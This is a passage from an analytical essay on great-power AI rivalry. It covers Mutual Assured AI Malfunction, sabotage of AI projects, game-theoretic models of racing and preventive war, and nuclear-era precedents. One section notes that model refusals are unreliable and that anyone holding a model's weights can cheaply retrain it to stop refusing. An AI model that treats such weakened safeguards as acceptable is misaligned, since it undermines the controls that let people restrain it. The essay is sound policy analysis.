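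In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a sprint to superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 in every 100 suspicious projects really are recursions, and that intelligence services recognise 90 percent of those but also raise the alarm over 10 percent of the rest. They would raise about 14 alarms, roughly two-thirds of them false. A government might accept those odds before breaking into a network, but would be unlikely to accept them before firing a missile. The risk of false alarms is therefore a good argument for having an escalation ladder and for staying near the bottom of it.

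Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility endangers any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Frightened states would consider sabotage even if nobody had written a strategy for it. But a declared policy of sabotage gives the other side another reason to hide its work, and makes a false alarm more likely to end in an attack. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

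The red line may be too unclear to enforce. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing it, the threatening state must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it is. The remaining conditions are that the threatening state has the means and the will to act, that the threatened harm outweighs the gain, and that the target responds to such incentives.

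Abecassis considers the red line the main weakness. AI takes over research gradually, and a rival can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. A company that trains an AI to program better also makes it better at AI research, whether or not it means to. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often extend its abilities after training. Once many AI systems are doing research, there may be too little time to notice and react.

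On timing, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. On vagueness, they argue that deterrence has never required exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft. Nobody knows exactly what one would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if NATO countries never shot any down.

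These examples show that a vague threshold can deter. They are weaker evidence that a threshold can deter when a rival can't see whether it has been crossed. Both sides notice a blackout or a foreign aircraft, but only the people inside a company may know how much of its research is automated.

Inspection would help, but Abecassis considers the plan for obtaining it circular. States are supposed to win inspection rights by threatening sabotage, yet they need inspection to know when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this problem by threatening assets unrelated to dangerous AI, but the target would treat that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with ordinary spying and building up to verification. That might work if the early information is good enough, which Arnold disputes.

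Abecassis would rather move the red line to an earlier point, either advanced chip factories or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders can monitor these much more easily, and there would be more time to respond. The serious drawback is that such a line would hold back advanced AI altogether, along with some of its benefits.

### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney name seven features that made MAD effective. A nuclear attack is a clear red line, the victim can see it coming, and the attacker's identity is known. The victim's forces would survive to retaliate, and the retaliation would almost certainly succeed. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand the whole arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney judge that MAIM lacks the clear red line, the visible danger, the known attacker and the shared understanding, and that the other three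 features are uncertain.

Hendrycks and Khoja object that these are standards for retaliation, and that under MAIM the victim does not need to identify the saboteur because sabotage delays the project either way. This answer works for denial but fits badly with the escalation ladder, whose early rungs are meant to send a message. A state attacked anonymously cannot tell whose line it crossed or how to prevent the next attack. It may blame the wrong country or mistake the sabotage for a software fault. To make its message understood, the saboteur has to give up some deniability, and therefore some protection from reprisal.

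The doubt about reliability is harder to dismiss, since denial depends on the sabotage working. Abecassis notes that developers monitor training closely and can restore a copy saved before the damage. Even the Stuxnet worm, he writes, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. He expects sabotage to slow a determined rival but not stop it. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, emphasise that the essential facilities are few and exposed.

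They may partly be using different tests of success. A six-month delay is a failure if the aim is to prevent superintelligence for good, but it may be enough if the trailing state uses that time to catch up. One reply posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article counts the theft of model weights as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the rivals. On that view, a state could pursue MAIM's goal through the ordinary spying that governments already tolerate.

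The saboteur also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. This complicates the argument of Hendrycks and Khoja, who cite the same kind of American threat as evidence that vague red lines work. If that threat has deterred rivals from attacking the power grid, it might also deter them from sabotaging data centres.

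### Why a state might race anyway

A state could fully believe the threat of sabotage and still continue its AI project. Rehman and colleagues argue that stopping the project is about as bad for the state as having a rival destroy it, since the state loses the project either way. It might as well continue and hope to finish.

A simple inequality shows what would have to change. Let q be the chance that the project survives sabotage, G the gain from finishing it, K the harm an attack does beyond the loss of the project, and R whatever the state receives in return for stopping. If losing the project counts as zero, racing pays when

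qG − (1 − q)K > R.

In the RAND objection, both K and R are zero, so any chance of success justifies racing. Suppose instead that G is 100, R is still zero, and sabotage works nine times out of ten. An attack must then do more than 11 units of additional harm to deter racing. If sabotage works only half the time, the additional harm must exceed 100, the value of the prize itself. Abecassis similarly argues that if sabotage merely delays a project, MAIM will need the threat of broader punishment, which is much more likely to lead to war.

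The alternative is to raise R. A state that stops while its rival carries on only loses, but if the rival verifiably stops too, the state gives up its chance of dominance and no longer has to fear being dominated. When sabotage works nine times out of ten, stopping is the better choice if R is more than 10. Threats and reassurance therefore support each other, and a state that threatened sabotage while speeding up its own project would give up half of its influence.

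Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM is useful even if a rival will not stop. They say that protecting a project against sabotage takes resources away from research, and that a threat aimed specifically at recursive self-improvement may steer developers towards safer methods. They add that if the rival hardens its facilities and refuses to talk, others at least learn that its intentions are hostile. This last claim seems too strong, because a company may harden its systems out of fear of criminals or because its government has told it to protect its secrets from spies.

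Hardening also blocks the least escalatory forms of sabotage first. Once good security has shut out spies and hackers, a state that still feels threatened has little left except physical attack. Delaney therefore advises anyone who wants MAIM to succeed not to pursue level 5, the strongest level of cybersecurity, because missile strikes are less likely when cyberattacks work. He says those who would rather see the United States race should instead harden data centres, distribute training and commit to severe retaliation.

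Mazarr also wants dispersed and well-defended AI infrastructure, but he combines it with promises not to attack the other side's infrastructure. Karl Mueller, his co-author on the earlier RAND critique, takes a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). These proposals seem safer if progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects. If a recursion could settle the contest in months, rivals would fear a well-protected leader above all.

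### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the forecast into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur. He gives a rough probability for each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

The first, which he puts at 70 percent, is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. China watches American progress closely, but many influential people there doubt that present methods lead to superintelligence. The second, at 60 percent, is that China will respond with attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. It would have strong reasons to protect its sovereignty, but it might fear escalation or believe it can catch up. The third, also at 60 percent, is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The American public has little interest in global dominance,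 but hawkish leaders might refuse to look weak.

Multiplied together, these give 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 percent. The same figures also give the chances of the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
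| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

In the third row, sabotage fails to make the United States back down in two of every five cases, which should worry supporters of MAIM. Some of those cases would lead to war, and in others the United States might continue its work in better-protected facilities.

All three figures are one researcher's judgement, and small changes in them matter to the result. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 percent. The figures also depend on one another. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back, so anyone who lowers the third figure should probably lower the second too.

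Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, but his first two claims already give a 42 percent chance of that. The 25 percent is better understood as the chance that sabotage happens and the United States then gives way. It excludes the most successful form of deterrence, in which American leaders hold back as soon as they understand the threat. China would then never need to attack, and the second claim would be false. The estimate may therefore understate the chance that MAIM works as its proponents hope.

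### Competition below war, or a way out of it

The lower rungs of the ladder are ordinary competition below the threshold of war. States already spy on each other's technology companies and break into their networks, and Snyder's reasoning explains why they dare to. The upper rungs are acts of war. MAIM needs both. A threat of covert sabotage is believable because nobody expects it to cause a nuclear war. But if sabotage only delays a project, a determined rival holds back out of fear of what might follow, which is closer to Jervis's view. If the first steps seem safer, states will take them more often, but rivals will fear them less.

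One possible result is a long period of mutual sabotage. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both programmes continued more slowly. That might be tolerable, and the extra time could be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer. But the rivalry would continue by familiar means, and the mutual sabotage would last only as long as both sides remained vulnerable to it.

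Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage can lead states to cooperate. They think states will accept inspection only when they have a strong reason to, and that the danger of sabotage could be that reason. The same threat could provide the enforcement that an agreement to slow down needs. Barnett and Scher are also interested in moving from deterrence to agreement, but they rate the risk of war under mutual threats of sabotage as high and would prefer an internationally coordinated halt. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" might be an alternative to racing, but puts more weight on cooperation.

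How the target responds to sabotage depends largely on whether the saboteur is willing to stop as well. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably also accept limits on its own, which would make it easier for the United States to back down. If China attacked while continuing to race, Washington would see the sabotage as an attempt to win and would probably escalate.

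Russia may be harder to satisfy. Delaney argues that it has more reason than China to sabotage other countries' AI, because it has no other way to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state with a weak AI programme might even prefer preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. An agreement between the United States and China that left both far ahead would give Russia little reason to hold back.

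## Formal models of racing, preventive attack and restraint

### Why a generous offer may not prevent war

A state that expects to be much weaker next year has a reason to fight now, even if its rival offers it very good terms. James Fearon explained why in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some agreement that leaves both better off than fighting. Rational governments may still fail to reach it because each knows its own strength better than its rival does and has reason to bluff. They may also face a commitment problem. A rising state can promise to share fairly, but once it is stronger it will want to reopen the deal, and no court can stop it. Robert Powell developed this idea in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), which Patell and Guest cite for the result that a shift in power can lead to war even between states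 with complete information.

In an example with invented numbers, two states divide a prize worth 1 every year. Each values next year's payoff at 90 percent of this year's (a discount factor of 0.9), so the whole prize for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and an even split is worth 5. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on, but the war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a year, or 1 in total after discounting. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war fought this year and a 0.2 chance from next year on.

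If it fights now, it can expect

0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.0.

If it fights next year, it can expect only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1.0, so from then on the rising state has to offer it no more than that. Suppose the rising state tries to buy peace by handing over the whole prize this year. Waiting is then worth

1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.9.

The declining state therefore fights. Both states would be better off with a permanent even split, worth 5 to each instead of 4, but the rising state would have no reason to keep to it after the first year.

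A much smaller fall would also make war the better choice, as long as it took the chance of winning below about 0.43 in a single year. If the chance instead fell by 0.05 a year for six years, the declining state would end up at the same 0.2, but its rival could concede enough each year to make waiting worthwhile. In the first year, waiting could be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, slightly more than war.

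### Sabotage in place of war

Now suppose the declining state can sabotage its rival's AI project at no cost, and that this prevents the shift with probability q. Success preserves the even split, worth 5. If the sabotage fails and the state finds out too late to fight, it gets half the prize this year and poor terms afterwards, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.4. Sabotage beats war if

5q + 1.4(1 − q) > 4,

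or when q is greater than about 0.72. If the state discovers the failure while it can still fight, sabotage is worth 5q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + q. It is then the better first move at any q above zero, because the state loses nothing by trying.

How soon a saboteur learns whether its attack worked can matter more than how skilled it is. A state that bombs a data centre can check the damage in satellite pictures, but one that corrupts a training run may not know for months whether the developer noticed and restored a clean copy. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, would keep the peace more easily if states could quickly tell whether sabotage had worked.

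The example favors sabotage because it leaves out retaliation and assumes that one success stops the shift for good. If the rival starts again every year, and the saboteur always learns of a failure too late, sabotage has to work more than 96 percent of the time to be better than war. Few covert operations are that reliable. States might still prefer sabotage because a real war between nuclear powers would do far more harm than the example assumes.

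### Why both sides might accelerate

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask why two countries might race even though both fear the consequences. War is not an option in their model. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The winner receives A, and the other receives B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm c, which represents misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

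Leaving the shared cost aside, a country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its expected payoff by

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If g is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. If g is smaller than c, they face a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable.

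The report by Abraham and colleagues keeps the payoffs as symbols. For illustration, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be one quarter, so that g is 20:

| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for it, 30 for the other | 50 for it, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

With a shared cost of 10, a cautious country is tempted to accelerate because doing so raises its payoff from 60 to 70. With a shared cost of 30, that temptation disappears, but the country still has reason to fear that its rival will accelerate. If the rival does, the country gets 10 by staying cautious and 30 by accelerating too.

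With these payoffs, caution is the better choice only if a country thinks the chance that its rival will be cautious is at least g/c. That threshold is two-thirds in the right-hand column, and it would fall to 20 percent if the shared cost were 100. Two governments could therefore both prefer a slower race and still accelerate because each doubts the other, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize ways to verify what a rival is doing.

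They also consider a longer race, in which AGI may arrive in any round and each country can respond to what the other has done. Both might remain cautious because each threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does. A country that accelerates first then gains only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts. If both speeds are equally profitable until AGI arrives, both countries can remain cautious provided that the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below c/g. This threshold is one half in the left-hand column of the table.

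A round can represent the time a country needs to catch its rival cheating. While AGI still seems many years away, it is unlikely to arrive during a few months of undetected cheating. Later that chance may be high, and a threat to respond in the next round is a weak deterrent if the race may end before then. A secret sprint would therefore be most tempting late in the race.

Abraham and colleagues show that when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, stable cooperation depends mainly on mutual caution being more profitable in the meantime than mutual acceleration. This condition is hard to meet when companies earn money from every new AI model. Regulation or public anger after accidents could change that, but Abraham and colleagues do not model where the profits come from.

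*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) comes closer to modelling rivalry below the threshold of war because it lets the United States and China sabotage each other. In its simplest game, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition more intense and less stable.

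His result on repetition seems to conflict with that of Abraham and colleagues, who find that a longer race can make cooperation possible. Both results are plausible, because repetition lets a country punish cheating, which favours restraint, but also makes striking first more valuable if an early setback weakens a country in every later round. The outcome then depends on whether the victim of the first strike can still punish the attacker. The RAND researchers agree that shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation, which in Root's final version would aim to stop the technology from spreading.

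### Which state would attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), colleagues of Frelinger and Mueller at RAND, examine preventive war directly in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They identify the variables that make such a war more or less likely and apply them to AGI in three scenarios. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

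The example helps to explain that finding, which may seem surprising because most of the debate concerns a desperate follower. Suppose that a state has a monopoly on AGI and a 0.8 chance of winning a war, but expects its rival to catch up next year, which would return the chance to 0.5. War now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. Waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, even if the state gets the whole prize this year. The strongest state in the example is now the one in decline, and it has more to gain from fighting than the follower had.

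The monopolist would also accept a costlier war than the follower in the original example. If its rival offered it the whole prize this year, the follower would fight only if war cost each side no more than 0.4 a year, while the monopolist would fight at any cost up to 0.7. These numbers are invented, and Burdette and Demelash may have other reasons for their ranking, but the result suggests that the danger would not end when one country won the race.

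The paper, which also appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, asks whether the race makes war more likely. The newsletter Import AI summarized its answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". The newsletter saw a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because telling leaders how powerful AI might become helps them prepare but might also give them a reason to attack.

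In the worked example, a national leader has reason to attack only if they believe that AI will cause a large, sudden and lasting shift in power and that an attack can stop it. If a rival took the whole prize for two years but then lost its lead, waiting would be worth about 4.1 to the follower, slightly better than war. If the lead lasted three years, war would be better. Leaders who expect to catch up soon therefore have less reason to attack, although their confidence might alarm a monopolist.

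Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues disputes the belief that AI would shift power so far. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, great-power conflict was like a wrestling match, in which the stronger side could throw the weaker even if it cared less about the dispute. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction in which states bid by accepting risk, so the side that cares more can hold out against one that is richer and better armed. In the example, the follower's chance of protecting its vital interests might therefore fall from 0.5 to 0.45 rather than 0.2, and the rising state could then offer enough to keep the peace.

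He also criticises crediting AGI with any power that physics allows. If it had such powers, every threat would be possible, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AGI research everywhere. Racing would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with those powers. A modeller who makes the prize large enough to produce a race faces the same problem.

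Fearon's argument is weaker when the stakes are smaller. He accepts that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that the time each side needs to adapt could matter. A power shift that does not threaten American survival might therefore still affect a war over the island. But he also expects mutual hacking to make commanders less sure that any complicated operation will work, which could discourage both sides from starting one. That mutual restraint would disappear if only one side could find the intruders in its own systems.

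### Promising not to use an advantage

If the problem is that a rising state cannot bind itself, one remedy is to help it do so. Under a strategy that Patell and Guest call restraint, the United States would arrange not to threaten its rivals' survival even if AI gave it the ability. They see this as in America's own interest, and note that at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a nuclear war.

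Two obstacles make such a promise hard to believe. The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain a state today may be trivial once the state is much stronger. The type-shift problem is that the state's intentions may change, either because new leaders take office or because the same leaders become more ambitious when domination seems within reach. Even an honest statement by today's government would therefore leave a rival uncertain.

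Governments usually make promises more believable by attaching costs to them. Patell and Guest examine four kinds of costly signal:

- Tying hands means arranging to suffer later if one breaks the promise, for example by making it in public. But voters may forgive a leader who deceives a foreign rival and wins, and a dominant state may no longer care about its reputation abroad.
- Sunk costs are paid immediately and never recovered. They fail because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it will pay them too.
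- Instalment costs fall due later whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. An aggressive state will accept them for the same reason.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the state recovers some of them if it behaves as promised. The United States might place assets in escrow, meaning under someone else's control, and lose them if it attacked its rivals' sovereignty.

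Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals because they don't rely on angry voters or on foreign governments that still have leverage. But the deposit would have to be very large. In the example, the rising state can take a share worth 9 after the shift, compared with 5 under an even split. It would keep to the even split only if the deposit were worth more than 4, or more than four years of everything the two states are competing for. A deposit of about 2.3 would prevent war if the rising state also gave up the whole prize this year. Even that is an enormous sum, and both sides would have to trust whoever held it.

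A stronger form of restraint would remove the option of attacking. Under what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, American AI systems would either lack the abilities needed to dominate another country or reliably refuse to use them. Developers might write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, or build limits into the hardware.

But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. A rival would also need to know that no secret system existed elsewhere. Patell and Guest add that an AI system that refused to design weapons might still contribute to research that led to them, or help build a successor without the same limits. Making the limits permanent would also be dangerous, because people could no longer correct a system whose goals turned out to be wrong.

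The case for restraint is stronger when rivals are uncertain whether the feared shift in power will happen. Let b be the probability the declining state assigns to that shift, and suppose it expects an even split otherwise. Without any concession from the rising state, waiting is worth 5 − 3.6b, so war is better only if b exceeds about 0.28. Patell and Guest's three conditions are that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States gets it and that Washington abuses it. If the declining state gives each condition a 60 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, b is only 0.22 and it has no reason to fight. At 80 percent each, b is 0.51, and even conceding the whole prize this year would not prevent war.

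A rival therefore doesn't have to be certain of American restraint to choose peace. If it thinks the United States has an even chance of gaining the advantage, it will choose peace when it is at least 44 percent confident that Washington would not exploit that advantage. If it thinks the advantage is certain, it needs to be at least 72 percent confident. These thresholds are low partly because the weaker state in the example loses only a share of the prize. If it instead faced destruction, which it counted as a loss of 10, a chance of just over 7 percent of being destroyed would make war the better choice.

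### Making the shift smaller or slower

Other proposals rely less on promises. Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" combines restraint with resilience. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would cooperate against threats that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would gather as much intelligence as possible about the other's progress and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part is resilience, which for Mazarr includes defending AI facilities, protecting power and water supplies, preparing for disasters, and learning to operate with damaged systems.

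He admits that promises alone would not remove distrust. His approach depends more on superintelligence emerging in many small steps, as he expects, and reaching some fields much sooner than others. This is the case in which the declining state loses 0.05 a year and never has a good moment to attack. If he is wrong about the speed, the promises have to overcome the same obstacles that Patell and Guest describe.

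Parts of the plan could also work against each other, because spying can look like preparation for sabotage, and investing to keep up can look like trying to win. Mazarr's evidence that leaders are not yet thinking in terms of a sudden victory is encouraging. He says most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. But he accepts that a single dramatic breakthrough could change this.

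Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled military capabilities as they appear. In terms of the example, countermeasures would keep the chance of winning from falling below 0.43 in a single year. A government can follow this strategy without trusting its rival, but it has to adapt about as fast as the rival advances.

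The effect of resilience depends on who acquires it. When a follower protects its ability to retaliate, it has less to fear from the leader's progress, and the leader loses nothing it needs for its own safety. When the leader protects its laboratories, however, it can make war more likely. If better security cuts the chance of successful sabotage from 0.8 to 0.5, a follower that would learn too late that sabotage had failed switches from preferring sabotage to preferring war. The leader could avoid this if its defences also prevented war from stopping the project, or if it combined them with credible restraint.

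### What changes with the assumptions

The commitment problem can arise even when neither side is aggressive or badly informed. It affects a follower and a monopolist alike, and both can foresee it. The conclusion that it leads to war is much less secure. That conclusion depends on a large and sudden shift in power, a war whose damage the attacker can bear, and the lack of a believable promise. Fearon disputes the first two for nuclear powers.

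The race games are sensitive to a different assumption, about how much a second accelerating country adds to the shared danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that it adds nothing. Suppose instead that one racer causes a loss of 30 and two cause a loss of 60. In the illustrative table, a country facing an accelerating rival would then get 10 by staying cautious and 0 by joining the race, and caution would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Their assumption is reasonable if a single reckless project would be enough to cause a catastrophe. It is less reasonable for accidents and misuse, which become more likely with every careless developer.

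Theft can make the race less intense in this model. If the country that comes second can copy most of what the winner has built, B might rise from 20 to 80. The advantage from accelerating, g, then falls from 20 to 5, and with a shared cost of 10 the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. If coming second were better than winning, perhaps because the first country suffered the consequences of all the mistakes, neither country would want to accelerate. The calculation ignores the other ways theft can harm relations, but it suggests that perfect security would raise the value of winning and therefore the incentive to race.

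Differences in belief are more worrying. In the basic model the two countries agree on the size of the prize and the danger. But suppose American leaders think g is 20, Chinese leaders think it is 5, and both put the shared danger at 10. The Americans accelerate whatever China does. China would have preferred mutual caution, but it accelerates too, because it will bear the danger anyway and does not want to fall further behind. The race starts if even one government is confident that winning is valuable enough, so persuading only the more cautious side achieves little.

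Better information may not solve the problem either. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in another chapter, thinks speed itself is the danger because it pushes companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal could make wars caused by misjudgement less likely. But the two states in the worked example know everything about each other and still fight, and a faster race could turn several small shifts in power into one large one.

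## Case histories and statistics from earlier rivalries

Governments have faced something like the declining state's choice before, when a rival was getting close to a nuclear bomb, and they rarely attacked. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons were targeted. Most of the attacks came during wars already under way. Before 2025, according to the political science site Good Authority, only two strikes had occurred in peacetime, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria.

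### Attacks, threats and decisions to wait

| Case | Stronger side | Could the target retaliate with nuclear weapons? | What happened | Delay to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1963–64 | United States, by far | No | No attack | None |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Yes, on a small scale | Threats, then border talks | None |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Israel, in the air | No | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq lost the reactor; the effect on its bomb programme is disputed |
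| Stuxnet and Iran, about 2009–10 | United States and Israel | No | Covert sabotage | Estimates run from almost nothing to about two years |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | United States and Israel | No | Open bombing | Early American estimates ran from months to two years |

In 1963 and 1964, the United States could have attacked China without fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation, and it seriously considered doing so. Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* describes a huge American intelligence effort on the Chinese nuclear programme. President John F. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing the programme or using covert paramilitary forces against it, and American officials discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials, according to the National Security Archive (2001), which publishes declassified documents. In July 1963, Kennedy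 also had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about stopping the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

State Department analysts thought that a Chinese bomb would change less than Kennedy feared. In an October 1963 study cited by the National Security Archive, they saw "direct military value" for China in deterring an attack on its own territory, but they did not expect a bomb to give China more freedom to act elsewhere. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes their view that even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry" in America's favour. They expected the United States to keep facing much the same problems, such as low-level border wars and Chinese support for revolutions abroad. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb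 the following month.

In the terms of the earlier worked example, the Americans judged the coming shift in power too small to fight over. This supports Mueller's claim that leaders' beliefs about a technology matter more than the technology itself. The case is less reassuring about a government that expects to end up weaker than its rival, because the United States already had tens of thousands of warheads and could be wrong without much risk.

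After Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969, Moscow signalled that it might strike China's nuclear facilities. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to such a strike. China by then had a small nuclear arsenal that could reach only part of the Soviet Union. Nobody knows for certain whether the threat was a bluff. Under this pressure, China put its forces on alert and agreed to border talks, but it kept building nuclear weapons. This suggests that threatening sabotage may be a poor way to get a rival to accept AI inspections.

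Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it began operating. The reactor was better suited to training Iraqi scientists than to making plutonium for bombs, though the raid is usually described as a clean success. Afterwards Iraq began a much more determined programme in secret, which Israel could not see from the air as it could the first. Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon when the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991. Defenders of the raid can argue that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb anyway and would have got there sooner with a working reactor.

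The Stuxnet worm damaged the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz without an air raid. It altered the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that about 1,000 machines failed. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Many analysts see later Iranian cyberattacks on American banks as retaliation, but neither side went to war. Stuxnet did well at avoiding escalation but less well at stopping the programme. Once outsiders had found and published the code, nobody could use it in the same way again.

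In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed some of its leading nuclear scientists. The United States joined nine days later with strikes on three sites, including the underground plant at Fordow. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, some at an American base in Qatar. A preliminary American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. Both estimates were uncertain because international inspectors no longer knew where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, so they evidently did not think the first campaign had been enough.

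### Whether strength protected a programme

All the open attacks in the table were against weaker states without nuclear weapons. The strongest states faced mainly espionage. Soviet agents penetrated the Manhattan Project, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, but it watched the Soviet programme without attacking it.

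The pattern has exceptions in both directions. China was weak in 1964, but nobody attacked it. Germany was a great power, but during the Second World War the Allies sabotaged and bombed the Norwegian plant that supplied heavy water for its nuclear research. Germany's strength did not protect it once war had begun, which matters for any crisis over Taiwan because the decision to start fighting would already have been made.

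Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, used statistics to study why states attack other states' nuclear facilities or seriously consider doing so. Their dataset covers every case from 1941 to 2000 that they judged to qualify. A history of violent conflict between the two states made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely (estimate 2.845, standard error 1.006), and this result is unlikely to be due to chance. Another team has since reproduced the estimate from the original data and code, which rules out a calculation error but doesn't test how well Fuhrmann and Kreps chose and classified their cases.

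Fuhrmann and Kreps also found, more alarmingly, that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter states, which accepted major consequences when they felt seriously threatened. But a state still trying to build its first bomb can retaliate only by conventional means. The finding is therefore weak evidence of whether fear of nuclear retaliation would stop an American or Chinese attack on the other's data centres.

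States have also attacked scientists. Researchers at Georgia Tech count at least four countries that captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programmes to keep weapons of mass destruction from an adversary. The United States and Israel allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union also carried out some. Delaney's ladder puts assassination on the same rung as a missile strike, but in practice states have treated it as something they could do in peacetime and deny.

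### Counting conflicts between nuclear states

Case histories can't show whether nuclear weapons make smaller conflicts more common, because many other factors affect conflict in each rivalry. Political scientists have tried to answer the question with statistics. Their usual unit is the pair-year, which is two countries in one year. For each pair-year, they record whether the countries fought a war or had a lesser dispute, in which one of them threatened, displayed or used force. They then compare nuclear pairs, in which both countries have nuclear weapons, with other pairs.

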